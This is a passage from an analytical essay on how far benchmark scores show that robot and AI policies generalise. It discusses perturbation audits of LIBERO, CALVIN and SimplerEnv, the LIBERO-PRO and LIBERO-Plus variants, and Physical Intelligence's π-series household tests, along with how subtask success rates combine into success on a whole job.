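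Image-recognition networks have labelled meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "school bus". These mistakes looked bizarre, but when researchers made people choose from the same kind of list, with no option to say that the picture showed nothing, people picked the network's label more often than chance. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a language model that can't produce an answer in the required format may still assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

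Firestone recommends removing such obstacles before drawing conclusions from a failure. If the failure persists, it is much stronger evidence that the machine lacks an ability. For example, nine image networks could learn to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance in judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. The networks chose between the same two labels as people, and the experimenters had ruled out sharpness of vision as an explanation. Firestone concludes that these networks lacked something people have.

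ContactBench allows the same kind of reasoning about a robot. Three policies usually failed to open the 80-degree door, but they occasionally succeeded, so the hardware, including the wrist, could make the movement and the fault lay in what the policies had learned. An engineer needs to know this to fix the robot, but a buyer mostly doesn't, because coverage concerns how well the robot performs, whether its failures come from its hardware or its policy.

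### Skill bought with data

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet gave a general reason to distrust the second premise. With unlimited training data, or enough knowledge built in by hand, developers can reach almost any level of skill at a chosen task, so that skill is little evidence of how well the system would cope with anything new. Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience.

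The argument also helps explain why short tests work for people. A learner with 40 hours of lessons has seen only a tiny fraction of the country's junctions, so if they handle an unfamiliar one well, they must have generalised. A developer, however, can record a machine at thousands of junctions, including the ones in the test. A program that only looked up the most similar recording might then pass.

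Skill gained from large amounts of training data is still skill, and Xue and colleagues' humanoid could open real doors. Training on a large amount of data can even change what kind of rule a system learns. Van Duijn and colleagues connect the Manhattan result with an experiment on the board game Othello. A model trained on randomly generated games passed tests of whether it had a coherent picture of the game, while one trained on human championship games didn't. Random play reaches unusual positions that good players avoid, just as sensible taxi drivers avoid strange detours.

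Firestone describes an experiment in which image networks behaved in much the same way. When shown a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, most networks answered "elephant". Researchers then retrained networks on pictures in which texture gave no clue to the object, and these networks used shape and answered "cat". Texture had been good enough for classifying the original networks' training pictures, so they had not needed to use shape.

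### The case for trusting a good score

The second premise has better support for language models than the failures suggest. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, which we would not expect if each benchmark measured a separate trick. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations (models at particular settings) from a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. All 96 had scores on each of the twelve benchmarks studied. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic, stood in for paid professional work or work with software tools.

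Zhu used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying quantities that could explain why scores are correlated. Using a rule fixed in advance, Zhu found a single factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and the economic benchmarks did not qualify as a separate ability under the planned rule.

Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the other scores accounted for about 77% of the variation, which is good evidence that success on one benchmark goes with success on another. Using three factors raised this to about 81%, so the benchmarks have some structure that a single number doesn't capture. However, the advantage of using several factors disappeared when Zhu switched to decision-tree methods, which fitted the data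 less well. Zhu concludes that the economic benchmarks measure "neither one capability nor many".

Part of the pattern comes from the models' release dates, which accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Newer models have better algorithms, but also more and newer training data, and a developer who trains a model in twelve skills at once will raise all twelve scores together. Adjusting for release date lowered the main factor's share of the variation in scores from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the drop could have been due to chance.

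A correlation also compares models with one another, whereas coverage concerns how much one model can do. If rewording the questions lowered every model's score by 30 points, the ranking and the correlations would not change. Zhu's result therefore gives a reason to expect that the best model on eleven benchmarks will be among the best on the twelfth. It gives much less reason to expect that the model will succeed at most real instances of the work, and it doesn't cover robots.

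Another reply to the sceptics, which doesn't depend on a shared ability, is that a large enough collection of narrow skills is as good as a general one for most purposes. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks, and argues that developers can pursue it without assuming that a single "intelligence" produces the results. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes ability-based accounts of understanding, in which good behaviour and success on benchmarks can themselves count as understanding.

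A robot might have one routine for doors with lever handles, another for push bars and another for round knobs. If these types make up 60%, 25% and 10% of a city's doors, and each routine works reliably on its own type, the robot's coverage is 95%. A caretaker would have no reason to prefer a robot that had a unified understanding of doors but the same coverage.

The collection of routines is harder to test, however. A tester can't learn anything about the routine for knobs from ten lever handles, so they have to know that the routines are separate and sample each one. The unified robot might also be able to open a new kind of handle, for which the other robot would have no routine. Like Burnell and colleagues, Dhar and colleagues reject using an average score alone. They favour systems whose success falls off cleanly as tasks get harder, because users can predict where such systems will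 fail.

### Evidence for the second premise

The most direct support for using a short test on robots would be a record like the one driving examiners have. Researchers could take 20 robots that had passed a three-door test and try each on a random sample of doors from across a city. If 19 did well, passing the test would be good evidence that the next robot would do well too, provided its developers had trained it in a similar way. The record would stop being useful once developers started training robots on those three doors.

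Where no such record exists, testers can build something like a keystone set for machines. They work out how a system might pass without the general ability, then choose instances where such a system would fail. ContactBench used look-alike doors to expose policies that had learned a fixed turn of the knob. This method catches only the wrong rules that someone has thought of. It works better if developers disclose their training data, because testers can then pick doors unlike any in the recordings.

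Measuring how a system succeeds can also help, as the wrist data did in ContactBench. With language models and similar models, researchers can sometimes examine internal activity. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small model on sequences of Othello moves without showing it a board. The researchers found that they could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that internal position, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This is better evidence that the model kept track of the game than a long run of legal moves would be, because memorised sequences would not have changed with the board.

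## What happens when robot benchmarks are varied

Robotics laboratories mostly compare policies in computer simulation, which makes it easy to run *perturbation tests*. These repeat a test with one feature changed, such as an object's position or the wording of the instruction. Since late 2025, several groups have run perturbation tests on the field's standard benchmarks, and some policies' success rates fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

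LIBERO is the most widely reported benchmark of this sort. Jiang and colleagues counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. In LIBERO, a simulated arm performs 40 tabletop tasks, each with a written instruction such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". The tasks form four suites of ten (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), and a policy usually gets 50 attempts at each task. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that policies are tested on the same tasks they were trained on, with the same instructions, objects and scenes. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and by too little for a person to notice.

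In CALVIN, a simulated arm operates at a table with coloured blocks and a drawer. The policy receives a chain of five instructions, and the chain ends at the first failure. The score is the average number of tasks completed per chain, over 1,000 chains. In the most common version, policies are trained in three table scenes and tested in a fourth.

SimplerEnv simulates real robot set-ups, so researchers can test a policy on a computer after training it on recordings of a real arm. Its test for one arm, the WidowX, has four tasks, each with 24 fixed starting arrangements.

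In their June 2026 audit, Jiang and colleagues examined these three benchmarks and two others that vary their scenes more. RoboCasa sets its tasks in computer-generated kitchens, and RoboTwin 2.0 randomly varies the background, lighting, table height and clutter in tasks for a two-armed robot.

### A policy that cannot read

Jiang and colleagues built a deliberately limited policy, which they call a probe. It has 0.09 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 7 billion for OpenVLA, a widely cited vision-language-action model. The probe cannot read text and receives each LIBERO task's number in place of the written instruction. Unlike bigger policies, it was not trained on large collections of robot recordings.

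| LIBERO suite | Probe | OpenVLA | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Object | 100.0% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
| Goal | 98.8% | 79.2% | 99.5% |
| Long | 92.4% | 53.7% | 98.8% |

The last column leaves out policies that developers refined with reinforcement learning, because the probe learned only from demonstrations. The probe's scores are slightly inflated because Jiang and colleagues saved several versions of it during training and reported whichever did best on the test. LIBERO has no separate set of instances for choosing a version, so any team could do the same. The versions from the end of training scored 98.2, 99.4, 94.8 and 88.0%, still well above OpenVLA.

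A policy that understood every instruction would score close to 100% on LIBERO, but so would one that had learned ten routines and was told which one to run. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a policy follows instructions, though these results don't show that the leading policies can't.

The shortcut works less well on other benchmarks. On the common version of CALVIN, the probe completed 3.24 tasks on average, more than RoboFlamingo, a widely used policy with 3 billion parameters (2.48), but far fewer than the best published result (4.78). It succeeded in about 60% of attempts on RoboTwin 2.0, compared with 96% for the best policy, and in 18.8% on RoboCasa, compared with 79.2%. These low scores rule out only this shortcut, but they suggest that ten memorised routines are not enough to score well when the scenes vary.

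Jiang and colleagues also checked whether reported gains were larger than chance would produce. Papers seldom give enough information to settle this. A common test divides the difference in successes by the square root of the number of instances where one policy succeeds and the other fails, and the published averages don't show that number. Suppose an old policy succeeds on 475 of 500 instances and a new one on 480 of the same 500. If the new policy succeeded wherever the old one did and on five more instances, they disagree on five, and the result is 5/√5, or about 2.2, which is above the usual threshold of 1.64. But if the two policies never failed on the same instance, they disagree on 45, and the result is only about 0.75.

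The auditors therefore counted a gain as provably significant only if it would pass the test under every pattern of successes and failures that fits the published scores. By that standard, 19.8% of the claimed new records on LIBERO and 19.7% on SimplerEnv were provably significant. The shares were 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, partly because fewer teams have reported results on those two benchmarks and the gaps between scores are wider. Many of the remaining gains may be real, but readers can't identify them from the published scores.

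### Moving the blocks

In CALVIN's training recordings, the blocks start anywhere within a certain range, but the official test puts them in the same places every time. Jiang and colleagues reran the test with new starting positions drawn from the training range and changed nothing else. X-VLA, the best of the three policies they tried, completed an average of 3.14 tasks per five-task chain, down from 4.17. The share of chains in which it completed all five tasks fell from 70.9% to 45.9%. GR-1's average fell from 3.24 to 2.50, and RoboFlamingo's from 2.37 to 1.87.

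The auditors tested only within the training range because a drop in score can have two causes. Suppose a robot practises on knobs that need 40 to 80 degrees of turn, but the test always uses a 60-degree knob. If the robot fails at 75 degrees, its score was a poor guide even to conditions it had practised in, and its developers have probably fitted it to the test. If it fails at 120 degrees, its skill may not extend that far, which is weak generalisation. The failures on ContactBench's 72- and 80-degree knobs were weak generalisation, since every demonstration used a 60-degree knob. The remedy for fitting to the test is a wider test, whereas weak generalisation requires a better policy or more varied training.

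Jiang and colleagues use the term *creeping overfitting* for the gradual fitting of a field's methods to its benchmarks, and note that newer policies lost more on CALVIN. That is true in absolute terms, but as a share of the original score the losses were nearly the same, at 25% for X-VLA, 23% for GR-1 and 21% for RoboFlamingo. Such similar losses could also have a simpler explanation, that the official positions are easier than most. Under either explanation, the official positions are a favourable subset of the positions the policies trained on.

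On SimplerEnv, the auditors created three versions of the task of stacking a green block on a yellow one. In the first, they reversed the instruction, so the yellow block had to go on the green one. In the second, the blocks started on top of other blocks instead of on the table. In the third, they sampled new positions for the blocks and the arm.

| Policy | Official test | Colours reversed | Blocks raised | New positions |
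|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 59.7% | 53.1% | 31.3% | 55.6% |
| Dexbotic | 44.8% | 47.6% | 27.4% | 38.9% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 25.3% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 16.0% |
| CogACT | 20.8% | 9.7% | 22.2% | 10.8% |

The two stronger policies handled the reversed instruction but succeeded much less often when the blocks were raised. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so a policy may do best by assuming that every block sits on the table, which is always true in the official test.

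The paper argues that all three changes stay within the range of the training data. Of 53,192 recordings of the real arm, 41 have instructions with the official colour order and 30 have instructions with the reverse. The evidence for the raised blocks is weaker because it relies on how often words such as "tower" appear in the instructions. Some of the drops in score may therefore reflect weak generalisation. The confidence intervals are also less reliable than they look. Each official score comes from 24 arrangements run 12 times each, but the intervals treat the 288 attempts as independent, as the paper acknowledges.

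The auditors also checked whether policies had memorised the exact instances in a test. On LIBERO, they generated new starting positions with the same program that produced the official ones, and ran each of three policies 10,000 times. The success rate of Spatial Forcing went from 97.8% to 97.2%, that of SimVLA from 97.3% to 97.6%, and that of π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, from 97.6% to 97.4%. On CALVIN, drawing new chains of instructions changed the average number of tasks completed by at most 0.11. Changes this small are within the noise. Moving a LIBERO test to a computer with a different processor sometimes changed whether an attempt succeeded, even with the same policy and starting state.

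So the policies had not memorized the individual LIBERO instances, and their scores accurately estimate performance over the narrow range that the generating program covers.

### Training next to the test

SimplerEnv does not restrict training data. When a policy trained on recordings of a real arm does well in the simulator, readers naturally conclude that its skill transferred from the real arm to the simulator. X-VLA, a model with 0.9 billion parameters trained on a broad mix of real and simulated data, succeeded in 92 of 96 attempts (95.8%) on the four WidowX tasks.

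Jiang and colleagues got nearly the same score without such transfer. They trained a separate policy of 22 million parameters for each task, using 120 demonstrations that a script performed in the simulator. The script performed five demonstrations around each official starting arrangement, with the objects shifted by up to 2.5 millimetres and turned by up to 15 degrees. Together, the four policies succeeded in 91 of 96 attempts, or 94.8%.

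One version of the probe shows how much it mattered where the training data came from. It used a larger network of the same general design and could read the instructions, but the auditors trained it on the usual recordings of the real arm, and it never succeeded. The auditors argue that a reader who sees only "95%" can't tell whether a policy generalised or was trained on data close to the test. They don't claim that their small policies are as good as X-VLA, and they adjusted the script that generated the demonstrations until the policies scored well.

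Their advice to benchmark designers follows from these results. The instances should vary widely in objects and scenes, so that a brittle policy has fewer ways to score well. Designers should either restrict the training data or have each team report how closely its training data resembles the test. They should also state how large a gain must be to count as an improvement, and have teams publish the result of every attempt so that anyone can run the comparison that can't be made from averages.

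Jiang and colleagues still recommend the current benchmarks for debugging and for comparing a policy with its own earlier versions. For now, they suggest that authors who would rather not report a weak benchmark cite the audit, and that reviewers use it to question small gains. Jiang and colleagues could rerun only a few policies, because most teams don't release both the trained policy and the evaluation code. They also couldn't check whether the ranking on any of these benchmarks matches a ranking on real household tasks, because there is no agreed set of such tasks.

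### New cameras, new wording and new tasks

In October 2025, two groups published similarly named altered versions of LIBERO. For LIBERO-PRO, Zhou, Xu and colleagues changed the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings. They tested OpenVLA, π0.5 and its predecessor π0. All three nearly always failed when the objects were in new positions or the task changed, though π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts on the Goal suite with new positions, where OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded.

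Individual runs suggest why. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the bottle of salad dressing with a tin of soup but left the instruction unchanged, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm reached for the place where it usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm still put the dressing in the basket. A policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when told to do both in a single instruction. The researchers conclude that the policies had memorised movements and scenes instead of learning the tasks.

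*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, changing seven features: the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instructions, the lighting, the background, the amount of noise in the images and the layout of the objects. The table gives each policy's scores on the original tasks, on all the variants together, and on four of the seven types of change.

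| Policy | Original tasks | All variants | Camera | Arm's start | Wording | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.6% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 79.5% | 93.3% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 68.4% | 55.2% | 31.2% | 77.6% | 91.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites | 97.6% | 67.9% | 55.6% | 21.7% | 81.0% | 91.0% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 61.6% | 65.1% | 21.6% | 61.0% | 73.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 55.8% | 10.4% | 38.7% | 70.5% | 93.6% |
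| π0 | 94.2% | 53.6% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 58.8% | 81.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 42.9% | 1.8% | 46.2% | 69.6% | 81.0% |
| NORA | 87.9% | 39.0% | 2.2% | 37.0% | 65.1% | 58.6% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 25.0% | 0.1% | 27.9% | 41.6% | 17.1% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 15.6% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 23.0% | 34.8% |

UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT differ by two points on the original tasks but by 27 points across all the variants, with most of the difference coming from the camera and image-noise variants. OpenVLA-OFT has a second camera on the arm's wrist, which moves with the gripper and has much the same view wherever the main camera is placed. Without the wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate when the main camera is moved falls from 56.4% to 10.4%.

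Some of these changes are large. The main camera could be up to twice as far from the scene as before, or far around to one side. As Jiang and colleagues note, the changes in LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus go beyond the training data, so a drop in score may show weak generalisation rather than fitting to the test. How much a drop matters also depends on where the robot will be used. The camera results matter to a company that sells robots for people's homes, but not to a factory that bolts its camera in place.

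The scores for reworded instructions are deceptively good. When Fei and colleagues removed the instructions altogether, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite, and its success fell substantially only on the Long suite. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the arm usually went for the original object. A policy that ignores instructions will pass any test that only rewords them, so a steady score after a change is evidence of robustness only if the policy was using the changed feature. Asking for a different object tests whether the policy uses the instructions.

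Combined changes also reduce success more than their separate effects suggest. If moving the camera left a policy with 80% of its original success rate and dimming the lights left it with 70%, doing both would leave it with 56% if the effects were independent. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs for each condition, and success was consistently lower than independent effects would produce. An unfamiliar kitchen differs in layout, lighting and camera angle all at once, so tests that change one feature at a time probably overstate how well a policy would do there.

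### How newer policies do

Newer policies have scored much higher on LIBERO-Plus than OpenVLA, a 2024 model that scored 15.6%. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ABot-M0, a policy built around a language model with 4 billion parameters, scored 96.8% on LIBERO and 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus with no extra training on the variants. In *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a policy that stores and reuses parts of its earlier successful computations scored 77.3% on LIBERO-Plus, and a version without that memory scored 73.2%. Both versions were trained only on standard LIBERO.

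ABot-M0 thus kept 83% of its original success rate on the variants, compared with 20% for OpenVLA. Much of that improvement came by 2025, when OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6%. ABot-M0 has the same weaknesses as earlier models. It succeeded on about 94% of variants with new lighting or backgrounds, but on only 66% with a moved camera and 61% with a new starting pose for the arm.

More varied training can close some of these gaps. Fei and colleagues further trained one version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied scenes. Its success with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and its overall score from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its success with new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same pipeline produced the training and test variations, so the overall score is weaker evidence of general competence than a similar score from a policy that had not been trained on such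 variations.

*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested a different kind of system, in which a general reasoning model controls the robot. The model takes in camera images, reasons in writing about what to do, and gives the next position for the gripper. Ordinary control software then moves the arm there. With the longest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80.6% of LIBERO attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 76.2%. At medium effort, both succeeded in just under 50%.

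On LIBERO, GPT-6 Astra scores 17 points lower than the probe that cannot read. Yet few people would choose the probe to control a robot in their kitchen, because it can run only the routines it was trained on. Agents built on GPT-6 Astra have beaten the best earlier policies on two other benchmarks, RoboDojo and RoboLab.

Tang and colleagues also trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, with reinforcement learning. It practised the LIBERO tasks in simulation without demonstrations and received a reward only when it completed a task. Its success rate rose from 1.6% to 74.4%. They then compared the trained model with a version of π0.5 that had learned from demonstrations of every LIBERO task.

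| Test | π0.5 | Trained reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| LIBERO-PRO, four kinds of change | 53.3% | 62.1% |
| A new task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| Objects with swapped positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |

π0.5 beat the reasoning model by more than 22 points on the standard tests but did worse when the task or the layout changed. A buyer who saw only the standard scores would therefore choose the worse robot for jobs that involve such changes. On LIBERO-Plus, which mostly changes what the cameras see, π0.5 lost 11 points and the reasoning model lost 12. π0.5 also stayed ahead when the researchers reworded the instruction or changed the look of the objects. It remained reliable as long as the movement from its demonstrations was still the right one.

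π0.5's average success rate of 53.3% on LIBERO-PRO is a poor summary of its performance. The four kinds of change count equally, so π0.5 must have succeeded in about 96% of attempts on the two easier kinds. A different mix of changes could have produced an average almost anywhere between 1% and 96%.

Tang and colleagues took the results for π0.5 from other groups' papers. They suggest that reasoning about a task generalises better than imitating demonstrations of it, but the two systems also differ in size, training method and how they control the arm, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Other results support the reasoning model. Training raised its success rate on the Long suite from 0.4% to 39%, although it had not yet practised any task from that suite. After further practice in a second simulator, it succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts on a real two-armed robot that it had never controlled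 before, while the untrained model succeeded in none. However, it needs about four seconds of reasoning before each movement, even on very fast hardware.

### Where coverage comes from

Other experiments have examined how training determines which instances a policy can handle. Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, started with a general version of π0.5 that failed at every task in LIBERO's Long suite. After they trained it to copy a single demonstration of each task, it succeeded in 33.5% of attempts on average. They then froze the large network and trained a small one to correct its movements, letting the robot practise with a reward only for success. The average success rate rose to 91.2%, and the rate on one task, putting a book in a caddy, reached 98.7%.

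When the researchers replaced the book with a different kind of object, success fell to 2.0%. In five other tasks, they swapped the starting positions of two objects, and average success fell from 88.7% to zero. A differently shaped bowl reduced success only from 98.7% to 90.7%, but a new shape in a task with a mug reduced it from 89.3% to 20.7%. Kowshik and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the old grip still worked.

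New colours, textures and wording reduced performance much less. The copying policy was about as robust to these changes as the one that had practised. Both used the same frozen network, so this robustness probably came from the network's original training on broad data. Practice added reliability, but mostly for movements close to the demonstrated one.

Practice can extend coverage if it includes more varied instances. The researchers gradually widened the range of starting positions while the robot practised. With objects moved by up to 20 centimetres, this recovered most of the performance of a policy that had learned from 50 demonstrations, without requiring new ones. The method worked when the robot could use the same grip in a new position, but not when the task called for a new way of handling an object.

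Reinforcement learning improved both this policy and Tang and colleagues' reasoning model, but when objects changed places, the policy failed completely while the reasoning model lost only 17 points. The training method alone therefore doesn't determine coverage. The reasoning model was a single network trained on dozens of tasks, and it had to use the instruction to tell them apart. Kowshik and colleagues' small network learned corrections for only one task, so its training did little to make it respond to anything that never changed during practice.

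Policies trained on the same data may share the same gaps. Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, built eight kinds of simulated task across 1,009 indoor scenes, such as picking up an object surrounded by clutter, taking one out of a closed drawer, or lifting a hot pan by its handle. The five policies they tested, including π0.5, had different designs, but all had received their final training on DROID, a large set of recordings from one type of real arm.

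The highest success rate of any policy on any task was 26.6%, for gripping an object by the right part, and no policy got an object out of a closed container. The researchers kept only scenes that a planning program with full knowledge of the simulation could solve, so the tasks were possible. Every policy's success rate was less than half as high with five or more objects close to the target as with none. In a sample of 200 scenes, reaching for the wrong object accounted for nearly all of the decline.

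The five policies also failed in much the same ways, despite working differently inside. Guru and colleagues suspect the cause is their shared training data, DROID, in which cluttered scenes and hidden objects are rare. This is plausible but untested. They also tried a system that combines a vision-language model with a conventional planner. In cluttered scenes, it did nearly twice as well as the best of the five, but its success also declined as clutter increased, so the scenes themselves may be part of the difficulty. Training one design on two different sets of recordings and comparing its failures would help separate these explanations. If the shared data is the cause, ranking these policies against one another won't reveal this gap in training, because they all fail on the same instances.

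## What a demonstrated chore or subtask shows

When a company films its robots doing household chores, it usually picks the chores itself. In Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the company's robots instead attempted "Robot Olympics" tasks that the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed on his blog. Holson had set a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each of five categories. The tasks included going through a self-closing door with a lever handle, using a key, turning a sock inside out and cleaning a greasy pan.

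Physical Intelligence started from a general model based on its π0.6 and fine-tuned it separately for each task by training it further on demonstrations of that task. Most tasks required under nine hours of data. The resulting policies succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. Their average *task progress*, which gives partial credit for completed steps, was 72%. If a successful attempt counts as 100% progress, the failed attempts got about 42% of the way on average (0.52 + 0.48 × 0.42 ≈ 0.72). The company calls these initial solutions and says the policies were often inconsistent.

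By its own count, the company won gold in three categories (for the door, the key and the pan) and silver in the other two. The robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, so the company attempted the sock instead of the gold-medal shirt. The robot could peel an orange only by using a tool, which broke the rules, so the company didn't count it. The robot also picked the key up from a table, whereas in Holson's version a person hands the key to the robot.

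The company used a fixed robot for some tasks, though Holson had mobile robots in mind. It doesn't expect a mobile base would have made those tasks harder. That is doubtful, because a robot that drives up to a sink will stop in a slightly different place each time. In LIBERO-Plus, a comparable change to the arm's starting pose greatly reduced success. The company did also run the key task on a mobile robot.

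### Learning a task and covering it

These results support the claim that the model learns new tasks readily. Each whole task is one instance for testing that claim, and Holson drew up the list, so the company couldn't choose tasks that suited its model. The company also fine-tuned a standard vision-language model that had no pretraining on robot data. This baseline never completed a task and averaged 9% progress, so a few hours of demonstrations weren't enough by themselves.

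There is much less evidence that the robot can open doors or use keys in general. Holson chose the tasks, but the company supplied the door, the lock and the socks. Neither its post nor its later paper on a model called π0.7 reports any trials with other doors, keys or socks. We also can't tell from the baseline whether pretraining taught the model something about handles in general or only helped it learn one particular handle faster. An engineer could find out by testing the finished door policy on ten other lever-handle doors without further training.

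### Tests in unfamiliar homes

The company had already tested an earlier model, π0.5, for this kind of generalisation. According to *π0.5* (2025), the training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. The researchers then tested the robots in three real homes that weren't in the training data. Given a single command, a robot had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer or clothes in a laundry basket. Each task took two to five minutes. The researchers ran ten trials of a task in each setting and scored them by task progress, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about 50%. They report that the model consistently succeeded at a variety of tasks in each home.

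Even if the researchers had drawn the three homes at random and the robot had worked reliably in all of them, this would only show that the robot works in more than about 37% of homes. That figure comes from applying the same standard as for the 29 straight successes, because 0.37³ is about 0.05.

In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. Each version was trained on the same number of unique samples, so only the variety of the samples differed. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control version trained on data from the test rooms. If the model had learned only how to work in its training homes, the control should have done clearly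 better.

In the same mock rooms, the researchers asked the robot to pick up particular objects. Training on data from more locations improved its performance with both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of object, but performance with familiar kinds improved faster. *π0.5* also lists persistent problems, including unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that are physically hard for the robot to open. A robot that can do chores in a new kitchen may therefore still fail to open one of its drawers.

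### Combining skills

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model that dropped the separate fine-tuning. A single model went through a door, made a peanut butter sandwich and turned a shirt the right way out, and it closely matched the specialist policies on these tasks. The results again measure task progress. In the door task, the robot gets one point for opening the door, one for driving in far enough for the door to close, and one for not bumping into the doorway. A robot that always opened the door but never got through it would score 33%. The scoring rules describe the task as opening "a self-closing closet door", and the paper doesn't mention a variety of doors, so the result shows that one model can do more tasks but not that it can open a wider range of doors.

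Other experiments in the paper do test generalisation. Ai and colleagues gave the robot 14 sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in the training data, and π0.7 followed clearly more instructions than π0.5 and π0.6. The score is the percentage of individual instructions followed, so a sequence can fail even when most of its instructions count as successes.

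The researchers also asked the robot to do the opposite of what the training data showed. When clearing a table, it had always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and now it had to swap them. Earlier models struggled, but π0.7 did much better. This is a good test of whether a policy ignores its instructions, as OpenVLA-OFT often did in LIBERO-Plus. In another reversed task, the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge. It could do this well only with a second model that generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

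The paper's most ambitious claim is that π0.7 can combine learned skills to do new tasks. The model could press the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker and wipe a pair of headphones, although the company had collected no robot data for these tasks. Longer tasks, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, were too complex for a single request, so a person had to coach the robot through them with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train a model to give the instructions, which worked about as well as live coaching.

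π0.7 also folded T-shirts with a large industrial robot for which the company had no folding data. For comparison, ten experienced operators, who had never folded a shirt with that robot either, controlled it remotely for three attempts each. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts, and the model succeeded in 80%. Every attempt began with the shirt flat on the table.

Variety in the training data again mattered. Ai and colleagues found that a model trained without the fifth of the robot data with the most diverse tasks did much worse at short new tasks than one trained without a random fifth.

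Ai and colleagues say success rates are often above 90% for familiar tasks and 60–80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They admit that they can't always tell which tasks are new, because the data may contain a related skill under another label. They think this makes little practical difference, since the user gets the job done either way. That's true of the tasks they tried, but knowing what is new matters for predicting success at other tasks, because a task whose parts are common in the data will probably go better than one whose parts are rare. This time the company chose the tasks itself, so the 60–80% may not hold for a list drawn up by someone like Holson.

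### From subtasks to the whole job

To do the dishes, a robot must enter the kitchen, collect the dishes, open the dishwasher, load it and close it. Suppose a company tests these five subtasks separately, and the robot succeeds in 86% of attempts at each. Multiplying the rates gives 0.86⁵, or 47%, for the whole job. This calculation assumes that 86% is the true rate for each subtask across all homes, and that the outcomes are independent.

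Both assumptions can fail. The robot in the earlier door example scored 86% in its test, but its true success rate was 32%, with 95% success on the 30% of doors it covered. Suppose all five subtasks have these same rates, with homes in place of doors. If the failures are independent, the whole job succeeds in 0.32⁵, or 0.3%, of attempts. But if the robot covers the same 30% of homes for every subtask, the job succeeds in 0.95⁵, or 77%, of attempts in those homes and almost never elsewhere, which is about 23% overall.

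| Homes the robot covers | Success on the whole job |
|---|---|
| The same 30% for every subtask | 23% |
| An unrelated 30% for each subtask | 0.3% |
| A different 30% for each subtask, with no home covered for more than two | 0.006% |

The success rate on each subtask is 32% in every row, so a buyer can't work out the chance of a finished job from the subtask rates alone. Whether the subtasks fail in the same homes depends on why the robot fails. A robot that can't see well in dim light will tend to fail all five subtasks in the same dim homes. If it has trouble with round door knobs, glass dishes and stiff dishwasher latches instead, each of these will rule out a different set of homes, and few homes will have none of them.

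The pattern of coverage also affects who could use the robot. If the same 30% of homes are covered for every subtask, the company could inspect homes in advance and sell only to those, where the robot finishes the job three times out of four. Only about one home in 400 is covered for all five subtasks if coverage of each one is unrelated to the others.

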